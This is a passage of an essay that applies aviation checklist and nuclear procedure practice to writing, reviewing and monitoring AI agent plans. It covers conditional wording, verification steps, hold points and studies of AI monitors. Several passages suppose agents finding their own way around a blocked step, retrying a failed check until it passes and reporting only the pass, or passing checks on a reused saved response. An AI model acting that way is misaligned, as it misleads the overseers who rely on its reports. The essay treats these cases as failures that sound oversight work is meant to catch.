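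The Boeing 777 has a more developed version, an electronic checklist described in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001). A box on the screen marks the current item and jumps to the next incomplete one. For many items, the system senses the position of the switch or lever and turns the line green only when the setting is correct. The words "checklist complete" appear only when every item is done. The system always offers the next checklist in the normal order, so a crew cannot unknowingly skip one. Boorman thinks this would very probably have prevented the crash of Northwest Flight 255. When the first officer turned to the takeoff checklist, the screen would have shown the taxi checklist instead, with its flaps item still incomplete.

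To estimate the wider benefit, Boorman and a colleague studied 81 accidents involving airliners with two-pilot cockpits. For each accident, they estimated the probability that a checklist error had occurred and the probability that an electronic checklist would then have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two probabilities and added up the results for each of three designs.

| Design | Estimated accidents prevented, out of 81 |
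|---|---|
| Keeps the place, but has no link to the aircraft's systems | 8.3 |
| Also senses many items and selects the right checklist after a fault (the 777's design) | 15.2 |
| Also warns the crew if they have not completed the checklist before takeoff or landing | 19.5 |

Both analysts worked for Boeing, where one designed the checklist and the other taught pilots to use it, and Boorman acknowledges that they were not unbiased. Some of the accident reports were incomplete, and nobody had tested the analysts' estimates by experiment. The comparison between designs may be more reliable than the totals, because the same two people judged all three. By their estimates, a checklist linked to the aircraft's systems has nearly twice the benefit of one with place-keeping alone, although the table doesn't separate the effect of sensing from that of automatic selection.

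Electronic lists can also introduce errors. One early device erased the record of skipped items when the pilot switched to another list. One manufacturer showed completed items in green, while another used green for items still to do. On a flight from San Diego, a pilot cleared the messages from the aircraft's alerting display, as the training required, expecting any that still applied to reappear automatically. They didn't, and the aircraft took off with two doors open.

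Sensing matters for AI agents because a tick shows only that someone believes a step is done. An agent that marks its own steps as complete is like a pilot ticking off a checklist in grease pencil. A separate program that queries the new server for the number of orders it holds is more like the 777's sensor. Some steps can't be sensed, though. The 777 can detect the position of a flap lever, but not whether the pilots' briefing was any good.

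### Which rules help a reviewer

Fuchs and colleagues generally trace operators' errors either to a lack of information they need at that moment or to a lapse of attention when they have it. A reviewer needs much of the same information as the performer, so the rules on wording should help both. Exact verbs, names and values show the reviewer what a step will change. When each step contains only one action, the reviewer can apply each guide word to that action alone. When notes contain no commands, the numbered steps include everything the agent will do. Headings that group steps by purpose probably also help the reviewer check whether each step belongs under its heading.

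Other rules help only people who must act quickly or remember their place. A reviewer at a desk doesn't need the items to follow the layout of the cockpit, or the lines to be far enough apart for a pilot's thumb. Boxes for ticking off completed steps are of no use before the work starts. Splitting a list in two to spare the performer's memory does little for the reviewer, who still has to read both halves.

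Leaving explanations out of a procedure helps the person performing it but makes it harder to review. The Department of Energy told writers to leave out anything useful only to reviewers, and Fuchs and colleagues wanted explanations moved from emergency procedures into training. An operator in an emergency has no time to read why a set point is 456, but a reviewer needs the reason in order to check the number. The department's solution was to keep the calculations, sources and known hazards behind the steps in a separate file, called the procedure basis. An AI planner could likewise show the reviewer a reason and a source for each value, and leave them out of the instructions that the agent carries out.

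Reviewers have limited memories too, and may need place-keeping during the review. If a reviewer without a check-off sheet skipped questions at the rate Swain and Guttmann estimated for checklist items, they would typically miss one or two of the 140 guide-word questions for a 20-step plan. That rate was not derived for reviewers, but a grid with a box for every question would take almost no effort.

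## Conditions and branches

Deleting the shop's old orders would be disastrous if the copy was bad, so the plan has to specify how the agent should decide whether to delete them. The nuclear industry's rules for writing branches are mostly about how to use a few short words.

### IF, WHEN and THEN

Appendix B of the NRC's 1982 guidelines for emergency procedures puts the condition before the action. A 1989 study for the NRC, *Techniques for Preparing Flowchart-Format Emergency Operating Procedures* (Barnes, Moore and colleagues), gives "IF the reactor trips, THEN trip the turbine" as a correct example and "Trip the turbine IF the reactor trips" as an incorrect one. (To trip is to shut down suddenly.) With the second wording, an operator who acts while reading could trip the turbine before reaching the condition.

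IF introduces a condition that may or may not arise, and WHEN introduces one that the writer expects. An agent that follows instructions literally reads "IF the copy is complete, THEN switch the shop to the new server", checks once, and moves on without switching if the copy is still running. Given "WHEN the copy is complete", it waits. It could wait forever if the copy has crashed, so a WHEN step also needs a time limit and an instruction for what to do when it runs out.

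THEN introduces the action that follows from a condition. Writers should not use it to join actions, as in "stop the pump, then close the valve", because this hides a second action inside the step. They should use IF NOT only for the second of exactly two possibilities. "IF the pressure is rising, THEN stop the pump. IF NOT, THEN start a second pump" treats steady pressure and falling pressure alike. An agent might also take the IF NOT branch when it failed to read the pressure.

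*Conditional Action Steps* (1992), a section of the Department of Energy's writer's guide, allows IF, WHEN, THEN, AND, OR and NOT, and rules out words such as "unless", "except", "but" and "only". The step "Delete the old database unless the copy is incomplete" puts the action before the condition, and the reader has to work through a double negative to learn when the deletion is safe.

An IF statement with no IF NOT still has two branches. When the condition is false, the reader skips the action and goes on to the next step. Reviewers can easily forget to check whether that is safe, because the second branch is not written down.

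### AND and OR

The NRC's guidelines limit how many conditions a writer may join with AND in one sentence, and say to put longer combinations in a list. One reason for a limit is that each added condition gives the operator more to remember. Barnes and colleagues discuss an instruction to start a coolant pump in each loop if the pumps are available and the reactor's water is far enough below its boiling point. The operator has to check the pumps, then remember the result while checking the water. That is easy in calm conditions, but an operator under stress might misremember the result.

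OR is inclusive, so "IF A OR B" also covers the case where both are true. The guidelines also tell writers to avoid using AND and OR in the same step, because the result can have two meanings. Suppose an AI plan includes this step:

> IF the backup is complete AND the order is over seven years old OR the customer has closed the account, THEN delete the order.

Call the three conditions A, B and C. The sentence could mean "(A AND B) OR C" or "A AND (B OR C)".

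| A: backup complete | B: over seven years old | C: account closed | (A AND B) OR C | A AND (B OR C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete |
| Yes | Yes | No | Delete | Delete |
| Yes | No | Yes | Delete | Delete |
| Yes | No | No | Keep | Keep |
| No | Yes | Yes | **Delete** | **Keep** |
| No | Yes | No | Keep | Keep |
| No | No | Yes | **Delete** | **Keep** |
| No | No | No | Keep | Keep |

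The readings differ in the two of eight cases where A is false and C is true. In both, the backup is incomplete and the customer has closed the account, so under the first reading the agent deletes an order that may have no other copy. The writer almost certainly meant the second reading. But most programming languages apply AND before OR, so a condition copied word for word into code would follow the first. Trial runs with complete backups would not reveal the problem.

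The simplest fix is to write two sentences, each with its own "IF the backup is complete AND". Another is a decision table, which lists combinations of conditions with the action for each, much like the table above. Barnes and colleagues include one for a statement of the form "IF A AND B, OR C", whose meaning otherwise depends on a comma. A full table doubles in length with each added condition, from 8 rows for three conditions to 16 for four, so it suits only a few conditions.

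### What to do when a step fails

Many plants with pressurised-water reactors lay out their emergency procedures in two columns. Ostrom, Hill and colleagues, in *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide*, describe how a team at a Department of Energy test reactor in Idaho adopted this layout. The left column contains the instructions for when things go as expected. The right column, "Response Not Obtained", tells the operator what to do if the instruction on the left can't be completed. They illustrate it with a deliberately simple job, changing a light bulb, which runs roughly as follows:

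| Step | Instructions | Response not obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify that the lamp is unplugged | Unplug it |
| 2 | Remove the old bulb | If the bulb won't come out, buy a new lamp |
| 3 | Install the new bulb | If the bulb won't go in, buy a new lamp |
| 4 | Plug in the lamp | |
| 5 | Turn on the switch to test the lamp | If the lamp does not come on, verify that the switch has power |

A reviewer can read down the left column to follow the normal job, then across each row to see what happens after a failure. The blank cell at step 4 shows that the writer has planned nothing for a plug that doesn't fit. Step 5 has a less obvious gap, with no instruction for a lamp that stays dark when the switch has power.

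In some stretches of the Idaho team's procedures, the right column was blank for several pages. To save paper, the team switched to a single column for those stretches, with a note before and after to warn the operator. There is less reason to do this in an AI plan on a screen. "Stop and report" is a sensible default for a blank cell, because an agent with no instruction for a blocked step may find its own way around it.

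### Steps that repeat, wait or overlap

Some conditions still matter long after the reader first checks them. Barnes and colleagues show what can go wrong when a flowchart splits the coolant pump instruction into two questions. If the first question is whether the water is cool enough and the answer is no, the operator follows the "no" line, which skips the question about the pumps. If the water then cools, both conditions are true, but an operator who follows the flowchart exactly never starts the pumps. An experienced operator would probably keep watching the water, but would be using personal knowledge to make up for a fault in the procedure. The text version does not impose this order on the two checks, though someone who checked only once could still make the same mistake.

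Writers can handle a lasting condition with what Barnes and colleagues call an override step, which applies throughout a series of steps and takes precedence whenever its condition is true. In the server example, it might read "IF the new server stops responding at any time during steps 3 to 9, THEN return the shop to the old server". The reviewer has to imagine the new server failing at each of the seven steps. If step 7 deletes the old server's orders, the override is useless after that, and following it could make matters worse.

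A repeated step needs an interval and an end, as in "Every 10 minutes until the copy is complete, check the free disk space". A step that depends on elapsed time needs a recorded starting time. One example procedure in Barnes and colleagues therefore begins by having the operator write down when the event started.

Steps that run at the same time are harder to follow. Operators of General Electric's boiling-water reactors had to carry out several emergency procedures at once, and had severe trouble keeping their place in text versions, so some plants printed the procedures side by side on one large sheet. According to Barnes and colleagues, the sheets were easier to use but did not completely solve the problem.

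Two lists carried out at the same time are hard to review because their steps can interleave in many orders, 252 for two lists of five steps each. If the lists have nothing in common, the order makes no difference, so the reviewer can check each one separately. If both change the same database, it is usually better to make the agent finish one list before starting the other.

### Protecting functions instead of diagnosing events

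In an emergency, the first branch is often the choice of procedure. Nuclear plants used to have a separate procedure for each event analysed in their safety reports, such as a particular pipe break, so operators had to diagnose the event before they could choose a procedure.

In *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives two main reasons why this changed. The first is that the old procedures mostly covered single faults, while experience at plants and in simulators had shown the need to prepare for faults combined with operator errors and unexpected equipment behaviour. Ten possible faults make 45 pairs, so writers can't realistically prepare a procedure for every combination. The second is that the industry wanted procedures to allow for wrong diagnoses.

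The newer approaches are based on the idea that operators generally don't need to know how the plant got into its present state to decide what to do next. A function-oriented procedure gives them steps for checking and restoring a vital function, such as removing heat from the reactor, whatever disturbed it. If they misjudge the cause, they can still see that the reactor is too hot and follow the steps for cooling it.

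These general responses may not be the best ones for the actual fault. The IAEA therefore recommends combining them with procedures for specific events, which give the best actions when the diagnosis is right. In one country, operators followed the event procedure while a technical advisor monitored the overall state of the plant. If the plant reached certain limits, the advisor ordered the operators to abandon the event procedure. When the two kinds of procedure conflict, the IAEA gives priority to the one that restores a critical safety function.

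An AI plan could similarly list a few facts that must stay true throughout. In the server example, the list might say that at least one complete copy of the orders exists and that the shop can take new orders. A separate program could monitor both facts, as the advisor does, and interrupt the agent if either stopped being true. The reviewer would then check the planned response to each failure without needing to foresee every cause. This works only for facts that a program can measure, and it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as sending customer data to a stranger.

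### Experiments with prose, flowcharts and tables

Barnes and colleagues cite Wright and Reid (1973), among others, for the view that ordinary prose is a poor way to give instructions. They also cite Kammann (1975), who studied telephone dialling instructions, which consist mainly of decisions. Readers understood complex prose instructions only about two-thirds of the time, and flowcharts could improve comprehension. Barnes and colleagues also describe a study by Aspinall (1976) in which nurses diagnosed illnesses significantly more accurately with decision trees. Many nurses had been relying on memorised lists of symptoms and could recall only part of each list, so a plain written list might have helped them too.

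Holland and Rose compared prose with lists and flowcharts for instructions of the form "if X, then do Y" in *A Comparison of Prose and Algorithms for Presenting Complex Instructions*. They expected the other formats to remove the difficulties readers have with OR, negation, conditions inside conditions and ambiguous punctuation. People who had practised with feedback found lists and flowcharts easier to follow than prose, especially when the conditions were complex. On first exposure, however, people were much faster and more accurate with prose. People who approve AI plans may therefore need some training before a structured format helps them, and a test on newcomers could make the format look worse than it is.

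Studies of programmers are less favourable to flowcharts. *Experimental investigations of the utility of detailed flowcharts in programming* (Shneiderman, Mayer and colleagues, 1977) tested whether flowcharts helped people write, understand, debug and modify programs, and found no statistically significant difference between groups with and without them. Understanding and debugging a program are closer to a reviewer's work than dialling a telephone is. In another experiment, *Flowcharts vs. Program Design Languages* (1978), software designers produced significantly better and more detailed designs in structured text than in flowcharts. They abbreviated more in the flowcharts to save space, which a reviewer of an AI plan wouldn't want.

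The evidence for decision tables is weaker. Barnes and colleagues quote Merrill (1980), who recommended flowcharts or decision tables for procedures with several decision points, but this is advice, not an experimental result. Barnes and colleagues describe their own techniques as hypotheses that still need testing. Ostrom and colleagues found that most guidance on writing procedures was "good practice" without experimental proof.

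Numbered text with the standard logic terms seems a reasonable default for an AI plan, with a small decision table wherever conditions combine. This format keeps the detail that flowcharts tend to lose, and software could draw a flowchart from it for reviewers who want one.

### How branches add to the review

Suppose a plan has ten two-way branches in series, and the two arms of each branch rejoin before the next branch. If the choices are independent, the plan has 20 arms but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. A reviewer who spends a minute on each would need 20 minutes to check every arm and about 17 hours to check every path.

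A reviewer only needs to check one arm at a time if both arms of each branch make the same facts true for the later steps. For example, a plan might branch on whether the new server has room for the orders. If it does, the agent copies the orders straight away. Otherwise, it adds a disk before copying them. Either way, the new server ends up holding all the orders. The reviewer can write that fact down where the arms meet and use it as a precondition for the later steps, without tracking which arm the agent took.

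This shortcut fails when an earlier choice changes the effect of a later step. Suppose that at branch 2, the agent moves the only backup to the new server if the old disk is nearly full. At branch 8, it wipes and reinstalls the new server if the shop is running slowly. Each arm looks harmless to a reviewer who assumes the backup is somewhere safe. But on the 256 paths that include both arms, the agent destroys the backup.

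To find such problems, the reviewer can note what each branch leaves different and look for later steps that depend on it. This is quicker than checking every pair of arms from different branches. Ten branches have 180 such pairs, which would take three hours at a minute each, and some hazards need three particular choices, for which there are 960 combinations. Better still, the planner can remove the difference, in this case by putting the backup on a third server in both arms.

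Jumps make the reviewer's job harder. If the plan can send the agent back to an earlier step, the number of possible paths is unlimited unless the plan caps the repeats. If it can send the agent into the middle of a sequence, the agent may skip the steps that establish the preconditions. Barnes and colleagues advise building flowcharts from a few basic structures, nested so that the overall organisation stays visible. The same approach would help in an AI plan.

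For each branch, the reviewer also asks what happens if the agent takes a false condition to be true, and what happens if it takes a true one to be false. Ten branches add 20 questions to the review, or five minutes at 15 seconds per question.

### RunAgent

*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out plans written in ordinary language with a few keywords. The system converts the plan into a list of numbered steps. For an IF step, a language model separates the condition from the instruction. When the system reaches that step, another model call judges whether the condition is true. If so, the system carries out the instruction, and otherwise it moves on. GOTO jumps to a numbered step, and a writer can put it inside an IF to make a loop. FORALL repeats an instruction for every item in a list. The researchers added it because language models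 told to do something for all items usually did it for only some.

Before starting, RunAgent also has a model list the constraints that a correct result must satisfy. After a step, one model call explains whether the result breaks any relevant constraint, and a second call decides from that explanation. RunAgent uses two calls because a single call sometimes reported a violation while giving reasons that implied there was none.

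The researchers tested RunAgent with GPT-4o, a 2024 model now far behind the best. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the middle column, they gave GPT-4o the same kind of plan that RunAgent carried out.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with a plan | RunAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 58.3 | 46.9 | 81.1 |
| Trip planning | 3.1 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| Statistics problems | 72.2 | 70.8 | 80.6 |
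| Calculus problems | 70.7 | 65.9 | 78.1 |
| Differential equations | 50.0 | 42.0 | 62.0 |

On four of the five tasks, GPT-4o did worse with a plan than without one. The researchers think it may have read the plan as a whole instead of carrying it out step by step. If so, a person's approval of the plan would have meant little, because the model was not really following it. RunAgent, which enforces the order of the steps, had the best score in every row of the results table.

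It is unclear how much of this comes from the keywords. When the researchers switched off the constraint checks, the calendar score fell to 75.4%, but they did not report a similar test without IF, GOTO or FORALL. RunAgent also makes many model calls per step, which could improve the answers by itself. In trip planning, a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 34.8% without RunAgent, more than twice RunAgent's score with GPT-4o. All these scores measure final answers, not whether the system took the right branches or a person could spot a hazard in the plan.

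Someone approving a plan with real consequences would have two concerns about how RunAgent checks conditions. Its model judges each condition from the record of earlier steps, so it could miss a change since the last reading unless the plan includes a step to take a new one. The model also judges conditions that ordinary code could check more safely. For "both servers hold the same number of orders", for example, code could query the servers and compare the numbers. Some other systems compile whole procedures into programs.

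The other feature is that once a step has used up its allowed attempts, a fallback model produces a result and RunAgent moves on without checking it. This makes sense in a benchmark, where a doubtful answer scores no lower than a blank one. In the server example, if the copy step kept failing, the agent would go on to delete the originals.

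## Verification steps

The plan for moving the shop's orders is written as if each step will work. The table of preconditions and effects lists having all the orders on the new server as the effect of copying them, but a real copy can stop halfway. A verification step uses evidence to check whether an earlier action had its intended result. If the plan has one after the copy, the agent deletes the originals only after checking the new server and finding all the orders there. These checks happen during the work, unlike a test of the whole procedure before anyone uses it.

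### Commands, equipment and people

The NRC's 1982 guidelines for emergency procedures distinguish three kinds of check, according to what each one confirms.

| What the check confirms | At a nuclear plant | In the server plan |
|---|---|---|
| A command went out | A light shows that the controls sent a "close" signal to a valve | The copying program accepted the job |
| The equipment responded | A gauge shows that flow through the valve has stopped | The new server holds the orders |
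| A person did the step correctly | A second operator confirms that the first one closed the right valve | The head of accounts confirms that the agent copied this year's database |

The guidelines tell operators not to treat evidence that a command went out as proof that the equipment responded. The operators at Three Mile Island made this mistake with a relief valve on top of the pressurizer. The valve opened when the pressure rose, as it should have, but failed to close when the pressure fell. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators trusted the light and did not heed other indications, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

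According to the President's Commission, the plant installed the light after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. Without the light, the operators might have looked harder for other evidence.

An accurate gauge reading also misled the operators. The water level in the pressurizer was high, and they worried that the whole cooling system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But the pressurizer level did not show how much water was in the reactor, where much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone.

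A reviewer can test a proposed check by asking whether the evidence would look different if the step had failed. The light at Three Mile Island fails this test, and so does a message that the copying program has accepted the job, since that message would look the same even if the new server's disk filled up a minute later.

### Why the reply should state a value

In challenge and response, both pilots should look at an item before one of them replies with its state. But Degani and Wiener saw some pilots read out the items without looking up from the card, which left only one person checking. The other pilot often replied without looking, especially during a busy approach. As their own safeguard, a few pilots gave all the replies quickly, then went back over the controls to check that what they had said was true.

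Many printed checklists called for replies such as "set", "checked" or "completed". Degani and Wiener wanted the reply to give the actual status or value whenever possible. In one incident report, a tired crew taxied out late at night with the autopilot still set to a landing speed instead of the takeoff speed. When the checklist reached the airspeed item, the pilots looked at their speed markers, which seemed normal, and one replied "checked and set". They noticed the mistake only during the takeoff roll. The pilot who reported it recommended replies such as "Altimeters 30.10", which take no longer to say. A pilot who has to say a number is more likely to read it, and the other pilot has a chance to notice if it is wrong.

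Stating the value doesn't help if nobody compares it with the right one. Another crew worked out that on a hot day, at maximum weight, they could take off only with the flaps at 5, not their usual 1. Both pilots acknowledged this, but then they set their speed markers and the flaps for 1. They acknowledged "flaps 1" on the checklist, which matched the flaps' actual position but not the setting they had worked out. One of them realised halfway down the takeoff roll and moved the handle. If the card had shown the required setting for that flight beside the item, the mismatch would have been much easier to notice.

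### Delta Flight 1141

A pilot can also state a value without reading it. Delta Flight 1141 left Dallas without its flaps or slats extended and crashed just after takeoff, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. The first officer had answered the flaps check in less than a second with "fifteen fifteen green light". According to Degani and Wiener, this reply covered the flap handle position, the flap dial reading and the slat light. It was the sort of reply they recommend, and it even covered the indicators that show whether the equipment has responded, but it gave the correct values for a normal takeoff rather than the actual state of this aircraft.

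The NTSB's 1989 *Safety Recommendation* gives a likely reason. The flaps were usually at 15 for takeoff and the light was always green, so crews could easily recite the answer from habit. At the public hearing, the first and second officers both recalled other times when someone had answered the flap question based on what they expected. Replies that state a value probably work best for items that change from flight to flight, such as the fuel load, because a pilot can't give today's figure from habit.

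A warning horn should have alerted the crew to the mistake, but it did not work either. Three weeks before the crash, an inspection had found the horn weak and intermittent. Mechanics replaced it and tested the system. The old horn worked after the repair shop cleaned it, and it went into the stock of spare parts. Investigators later found that a switch in the warning system had contaminated contacts and a bent tab, and worked only some of the time. The NTSB thought the horn might never have been the problem.

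One successful test does little to rule out an intermittent fault. A switch that randomly fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test, but only about a 3% chance of passing five in a row. If an agent repeats a failed check until it passes and reports only the pass, that report is similarly weak evidence. The plan should limit the number of attempts and have the agent report every result.

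### A second person

The NTSB also asked the FAA to ensure that airline manuals state which crew members must visually confirm each item. A second checker helps most when the two checks are independent, meaning the second person looks at the evidence without relying on the first person's answer. Suppose each person misses one error in ten. If the checks are independent, both miss one error in a hundred. But if the second person accepts the first one's word half the time, the pair misses 5.5 errors in a hundred (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055).

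Two people can also make the same mistake independently because they expect to see the same thing. Degani and Wiener quote a report about a valve that a crew had to close before a tractor pushed the aircraft back from the gate. The second officer said that it was closed, and the captain told the ground crew that the hydraulic system had no pressure. But the valve was open and the system was under pressure, which broke the tractor's tow bar. The reporter's only explanation was that crews look at the same switch and gauge before every departure and come to expect "closed" and "zero".

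A second AI model could similarly share the first one's expectations, particularly if it is a copy of the same model or reads only the first one's summary. Giving the second checker its own evidence therefore seems more useful than just adding a second opinion. Some checks are also hold points, where work must wait until another person releases it.

### Sixty ordinary flights

Accident reports can't show how often checks work. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a NASA study of 60 ordinary flights, covered checklist deviations, other kinds of deviation, and whether anyone corrected them. Berman, an airline pilot, observed crews at three airlines and tried to record every departure from the written procedures, however minor. He counted 899, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38.

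| Type of deviation | Number | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist use | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Primary procedures, such as setting up systems | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Total | 899 | 161 (18%) |

Crews caught about half of the wrongly configured systems, 32 of 62, and 14 of 18 errors on the panel that controls the autopilot. But of the 113 times a pilot left out a required verification, somebody corrected just one. Dismukes and Berman suggest that whether an error is caught depends on how conspicuous its consequences are. A switch in the wrong position stays there for someone to find, whereas a skipped check usually leaves no trace. In one case, the first officer swapped two digits of the heading to fly after takeoff while the captain was steering onto the runway. The captain did not check it, and the aircraft might have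 turned towards other traffic if Berman hadn't spoken up.

These numbers are small compared with the number of opportunities for error. One airline's ten checklists had 197 challenge and response items in total, and a pilot could deviate on each in several ways, such as by not looking or by using the wrong words. A rough calculation supports the researchers' estimate that the error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%. The average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight is 1.6% of 197, and if each item offers four ways to deviate, the rate falls to 0.4%. On the 31 flights for which the researchers traced the consequences, 89% of deviations had no discernible outcome, and about 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as at the wrong speed.

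Crews can be very reliable overall and still be poor at catching the deviations that do occur. But the 18% figure probably understates how many they noticed, because a pilot may see a trivial lapse and let it go, which Berman could not detect. Earlier studies reported higher figures (36% from cockpit observations and 63% from a flight simulator), but they probably did not count such minor deviations. Berman was also the only observer, so nobody could test the reliability of his counts. He had to judge where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads.

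Rank also made a difference. Captains corrected 28% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but first officers corrected only 12% of those that captains made. The study can't show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or were more reluctant to speak up. Naming a second checker isn't enough if that person finds it hard to object.

### Looking without seeing

In 43 of the checklist deviations, a pilot replied without effectively looking at the item. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, describe a captain who answered that the doors were closed while looking down at a flight bag. A cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain looked at a switch that was off and replied "On". Berman and Dismukes call this "looking without seeing", in which people see what they expect to see. Pilots may not realise that their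 checking has become careless, because the item is nearly always in the right position and nothing happens when they skip the check.

Some checklist items grouped several checks under one reply, which made it easy to leave some out. At one airline, the reply to "hydraulics" was "Set and checked", which covered pump switches overhead and pressure gauges on the front panel. Some pilots looked only at the switches. The reply to "Pressurization" was "Checked", which covered four switches and two indicators. Dismukes and Berman recommend splitting such items, or at least requiring a reply for each part, although a longer list gives pilots more items to miss.

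They suggest "Differential 2.0" as a possible reply for pressurisation, giving the difference in pressure between the cabin and the outside air. In Berman and Dismukes's imagined version of the Helios flight, the captain sees that the needle has moved off the bottom of the gauge and replies "Checked", although the cabin is not holding enough pressure. A captain who had to read out the number might have noticed that it was too low.

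Berman and Dismukes also saw a pilot point to each overhead item while giving the reply, which drew both pilots' attention to the item and slowed them down a little. The researchers want airlines to teach this, but they did not test how many more errors it would catch.

### Writing a check for an agent

"Make sure the copy worked" leaves an agent free to decide what counts as working. A verification step in an AI plan should instead name the source of the evidence, the expected value and what to do if the check fails. For the server plan, it could read:

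> 2. Verify the copy of database "orders".
>
> Evidence: the order count and checksum that the checking program reads from shop-old-1 and shop-new-1 after step 1 finishes.
>
> Expected: 48,210 orders on each server and identical checksums.
>
> IF any value differs from the expected value OR the program cannot read it, THEN stop and report to the database manager.

A checksum is a number calculated from the whole contents of a file or database, so almost any change to them changes the checksum. The order count alone would be weak evidence, because a copy with every price set to zero would still have 48,210 orders. The last line treats a missing reading as a failure. Without that instruction, an agent might carry on after the checking program crashed, because it had seen no difference.

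The reviewer can apply guide words to checks as well as actions. If the check is "omitted", the agent may delete the originals with no good copy. If it is "too early", the program reads the new server while the copy is still running. If it checks the "wrong object", the program reads the old server twice, so the values always match.

A separate program provides the evidence because the agent's own report, like a ticked box, shows only that the agent believes the copy succeeded. The program should save its results where the agent can't edit them. The saved results also make it possible to see when a check was skipped, which was rarely possible in the cockpit.

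No count or checksum can show whether an agent's summary of customer complaints is fair, so a person may have to read some of the complaints. A check matters most just before a step that the agent can't undo. For routine steps that the agent can easily undo, a check may not be worth the extra text the reviewer has to read.

### Finding the evidence in an agent's record

An agent on a long job makes many decisions that nobody wrote into the plan, so a user also needs to find the ones worth checking afterwards. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models could help with this in software work. They asked eight models to act as monitors, which look for decisions the user should verify and point to the evidence. The researchers built three sets of 100 examples:

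- *SpecGAP* contains software and its requirements document, from which the researchers deleted 484 conditions in total. The monitor has to notice behaviour that the document no longer specifies, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
- *SilentSwap* leaves the document intact but changes five behaviours in each piece of software, 500 in total. The researchers kept only changes that still passed the software's existing tests.
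- *FeedbackTrace* uses records of real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection.

Human reviewers checked the answers for all three sets. SilentSwap shows the limits of passing tests as evidence, since all 500 of its changes altered documented behaviour in ways the existing tests did not cover.

The researchers also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a way to organise the evidence. For a session record, ordinary code groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, and links every item to its place in the original. This step involves no judgment and no AI model. The monitor then reads the organised version and selects what the user should check.

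For each set, the table gives the eight models' average score for locating evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fixed rules, not another AI model, produced the scores. The rules differ between sets, so only numbers within the same row are comparable.

| Test set | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.51 | 0.56 |

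Every model located evidence better with the organised version on all three sets. But in the real sessions, the best models cited relevant evidence only 61% of the time, even though the score required just one match. For three of the models, the average score on FeedbackTrace with the original material fell from 0.67 for the shortest third of the records to 0.42 for the longest third.

With the organised evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on SilentSwap for locating the changed code rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60. So a person would still have to read the evidence as well as the monitor's explanation of it.

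Sun and colleagues then added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a set of reviews at different stages of a job. One review looks for important choices that the plan or the user's request leaves open, another examines changes to the planned approach, and a third checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They tested the system on five research tasks based on problems that had occurred in real work with agents. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the reviews and in none without them.

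One case closely resembles the light at Three Mile Island. The agent's checks of its connection to an outside service passed only because the program had reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. The review found no live request in the records, so Codex told the user that the connection was still unverified.

The five cases were chosen to illustrate the method, so they can't show how often it would work. The researchers also did not measure whether users made better decisions with it. Codex was not an independent reviewer because it was reviewing its own work, although it had to look at the records and not just its own account of them.

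The review of ambiguous plans is the most relevant to approval because it can happen before the agent acts. In the example, the plan called for the agent to improve a model's accuracy (the share of all its answers that are right) and its recall (the share of target cases it finds). Improving one can make the other worse, and the plan did not prioritize either. The review exposed this gap, and Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy. A planner that had to write an expected value for its final check might have found the same gap, since it would have had to decide how much recall it could give up for better accuracy.

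## Hold points and approval during execution

A hold point is a marked place where work stops until a named person or body releases it. A verification step stops an agent only when the evidence looks wrong. Otherwise the agent continues by itself, even if the company would regret the next step.

Suppose the next step in the plan for moving the shop's orders is to delete the originals. If there is a hold point before that step, the agent can't delete anything until the head of accounts agrees, and it must treat silence as a no. Other precautions don't require anyone's agreement. The agent can read a caution that the deletion is permanent and carry on. It can pause informally and post "Deleting the old orders soon, let me know if that's a problem", but nobody has to answer. A planned wait of a day gives people time to object, but it ends even if nobody has responded.

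### Hold points in nuclear rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the federal rules for US reactors, covers hold points in a 1970 appendix on quality assurance. A hold point is a mandatory inspection that a designated representative must carry out or witness. Work "shall not proceed" past it without that person's consent, and the plant's documents must show exactly where it is. The Commission uses nearly the same wording in its rules for storing spent fuel. The appendix does not list which steps need a hold point. Its only guidance is that controls should match an item's importance to safety.

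The appendix also requires that the inspector be someone other than the person who did the work. Quality assurance staff need enough authority to raise problems and enough independence from cost and schedule. Plants must use tags, stamps or similar marks to show which items have passed, so that nobody skips an inspection by accident. If an item fails, the plant keeps it apart from the others and follows a written procedure to accept, reject, repair or rework it.

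An example in the Department of Energy's writer's guide places the words "Hold Point:" above a step for tightening bolts with a wrench set at 90 foot-pounds. Below the step is a blank line labelled "QA Inspector", for quality assurance. A line with no label is for the worker's own initials, so the label shows that someone else has to sign. Two actions that each need a signature must be separate steps.

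The example is a little confusing because the hold is marked before the step, but the inspector checks the bolts after the worker has tightened them. A reader could think the worker must wait before tightening the bolts. An AI plan would be clearer if the hold had its own number, between the step being inspected and the step that must wait for the inspection.

### Where to put a hold

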